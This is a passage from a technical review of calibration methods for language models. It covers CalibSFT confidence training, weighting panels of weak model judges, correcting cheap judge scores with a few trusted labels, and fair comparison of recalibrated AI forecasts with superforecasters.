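Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate. Using the success rate alone would give every answer to a question the same target, so the model would not learn to give its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. Using correctness alone would train it to report only 0% or 100%.

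Even with the mixture, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. So the researchers picked equal numbers of answers for each target value. They trained the model to copy reasoning only from right answers, but used wrong answers to teach it low confidence.

Starting with CalibSFT improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With RLCR, the average ECE fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on eight other benchmarks. All five methods still had calibration errors of 17 to 19 points on the other benchmarks, so this training also carries over only partly to other tasks. It also requires answers that a program can check, whereas the argument judge learned from expert ratings.

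### Keeping weak judges

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that a team with many model judges should keep nearly all of them, instead of keeping only the most accurate as teams usually do, if it has enough labelled cases to learn how far to trust each one. If judges make mistakes independently, the best weight for the vote of a judge that is right with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero only when p is exactly 50%. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets +0.85. One that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85 and is just as useful, because its vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

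Adding up these weights makes a panel overconfident if the judges share mistakes. When ten judges with 70% accuracy agree, the weights add up to a probability of 99.98%, but if the judges always agree, the true probability is still 70%. Li therefore recalibrates the panel's probability with beta calibration, a form of Platt scaling that allows different corrections near 0% and near 100%.

Li compared whole panels of 38 to 174 judges with their most accurate members on four benchmarks. Before recalibration, smaller panels often did better. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges had a log score of 0.589, against 1.224 for all 38 (lower is better). After recalibration, the full panel was slightly ahead, with 0.016 against 0.019, and on RewardBench 2 it led by 0.006 to 0.013. Li recommends using at least about 30 labelled cases and leaving out judges that often give unreadable verdicts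 or reliably perform below chance.

These log scores are suspiciously good. On JudgeBench, a simple majority vote was right 70% of the time, yet its log score after recalibration was 0.023. Each case where the right answer gets less than 50% probability adds at least 0.69 to the total before averaging, so at most about 3% of cases can be like this. An increasing recalibration rule could achieve this only if the votes already separated the two answers almost perfectly at some other threshold, or if nearly all the right answers had the same label, which the rule could then always favour. The argument for keeping weak judges is sound in theory, because extra information can't hurt if it is used optimally, but these results are weak evidence that it works in practice.

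### Using a few trusted labels

Another approach is to have a cheap judge score everything and use a few trusted labels to correct its scores. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a rising curve from the cheap scores to the trusted ones by isotonic regression. The curve can also take account of the length of a response, since judges often overrate long ones. The estimated quality of a system is then

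average corrected score + average remaining error on the labelled responses

If the corrected scores average 0.72 and the trusted scores are on average 0.02 lower than the curve predicts, the estimate is 0.70. Each response's remaining error is calculated using a curve fitted without that response, because including it would make the curve look more accurate than it is.

The main test used responses from five systems to 4,961 prompts. GPT-4.1 Nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores. The correction lowered the typical error in a system's average score from 0.083 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. Rankings improved less, from 91% to 94% of pairs in the right order, because the main error in the raw scores was in their overall level. Since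 the trusted scores came from GPT-5, the test shows only that a cheap model's corrected scores can approximate an expensive model's, not that either model's scores match people's judgements.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the curve on 50 to 200 trusted labels from each new system. One of the five systems gave deliberately unhelpful responses, and the corrected judge overrated them by 0.31. The check detected this, and they advise against reporting an absolute score in such a case. The check measures only the average error, so it would miss a judge that overrates one kind of response and underrates another by the same amount.

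The curve also depends on the base rate of the labelled cases. In a separate test, about 51% of the cases were positive. When only 30% of the labelled cases were positive, the curve's estimate was off by 0.14, while the correction based on a judge's sensitivity and specificity was off by less than 0.007. When the base rates matched, the curve's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the other correction. The curve is therefore the better choice when the labelled cases are a random sample of the ones being judged.

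### Comparing a corrected model with uncorrected people

A recalibrated model has an advantage over people whose forecasts were not recalibrated. On the 498 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.1110. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1125 before Platt scaling, using the best of several ways of combining its forecasts, and its final score after Platt scaling was 0.1076. The system therefore led only after the correction, and its small lead was not statistically significant.

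Alur and colleagues say that correcting the human forecasts too is "arguably required" for a fair comparison, citing FutureSearch's critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. FutureSearch declares a conflict of interest, because simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. The best multiplier for the log odds of the superforecasters' median forecasts was 1.72, almost the same as the √3 (about 1.73) used for the AI system, so these forecasts were also too cautious. The AI system stayed ahead after both corrections, even though the researchers knew the outcomes when they chose the human multiplier.

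Whether people's forecasts should be corrected too depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding whose forecasts to buy can fairly compare them as delivered, because the correction is part of the AI system. But a test of whether the system judges events better than people do should correct both sets of forecasts by the same method, with multipliers fixed in advance or fitted on other questions. Comparing AUROCs requires no correction, because Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change AUROC.
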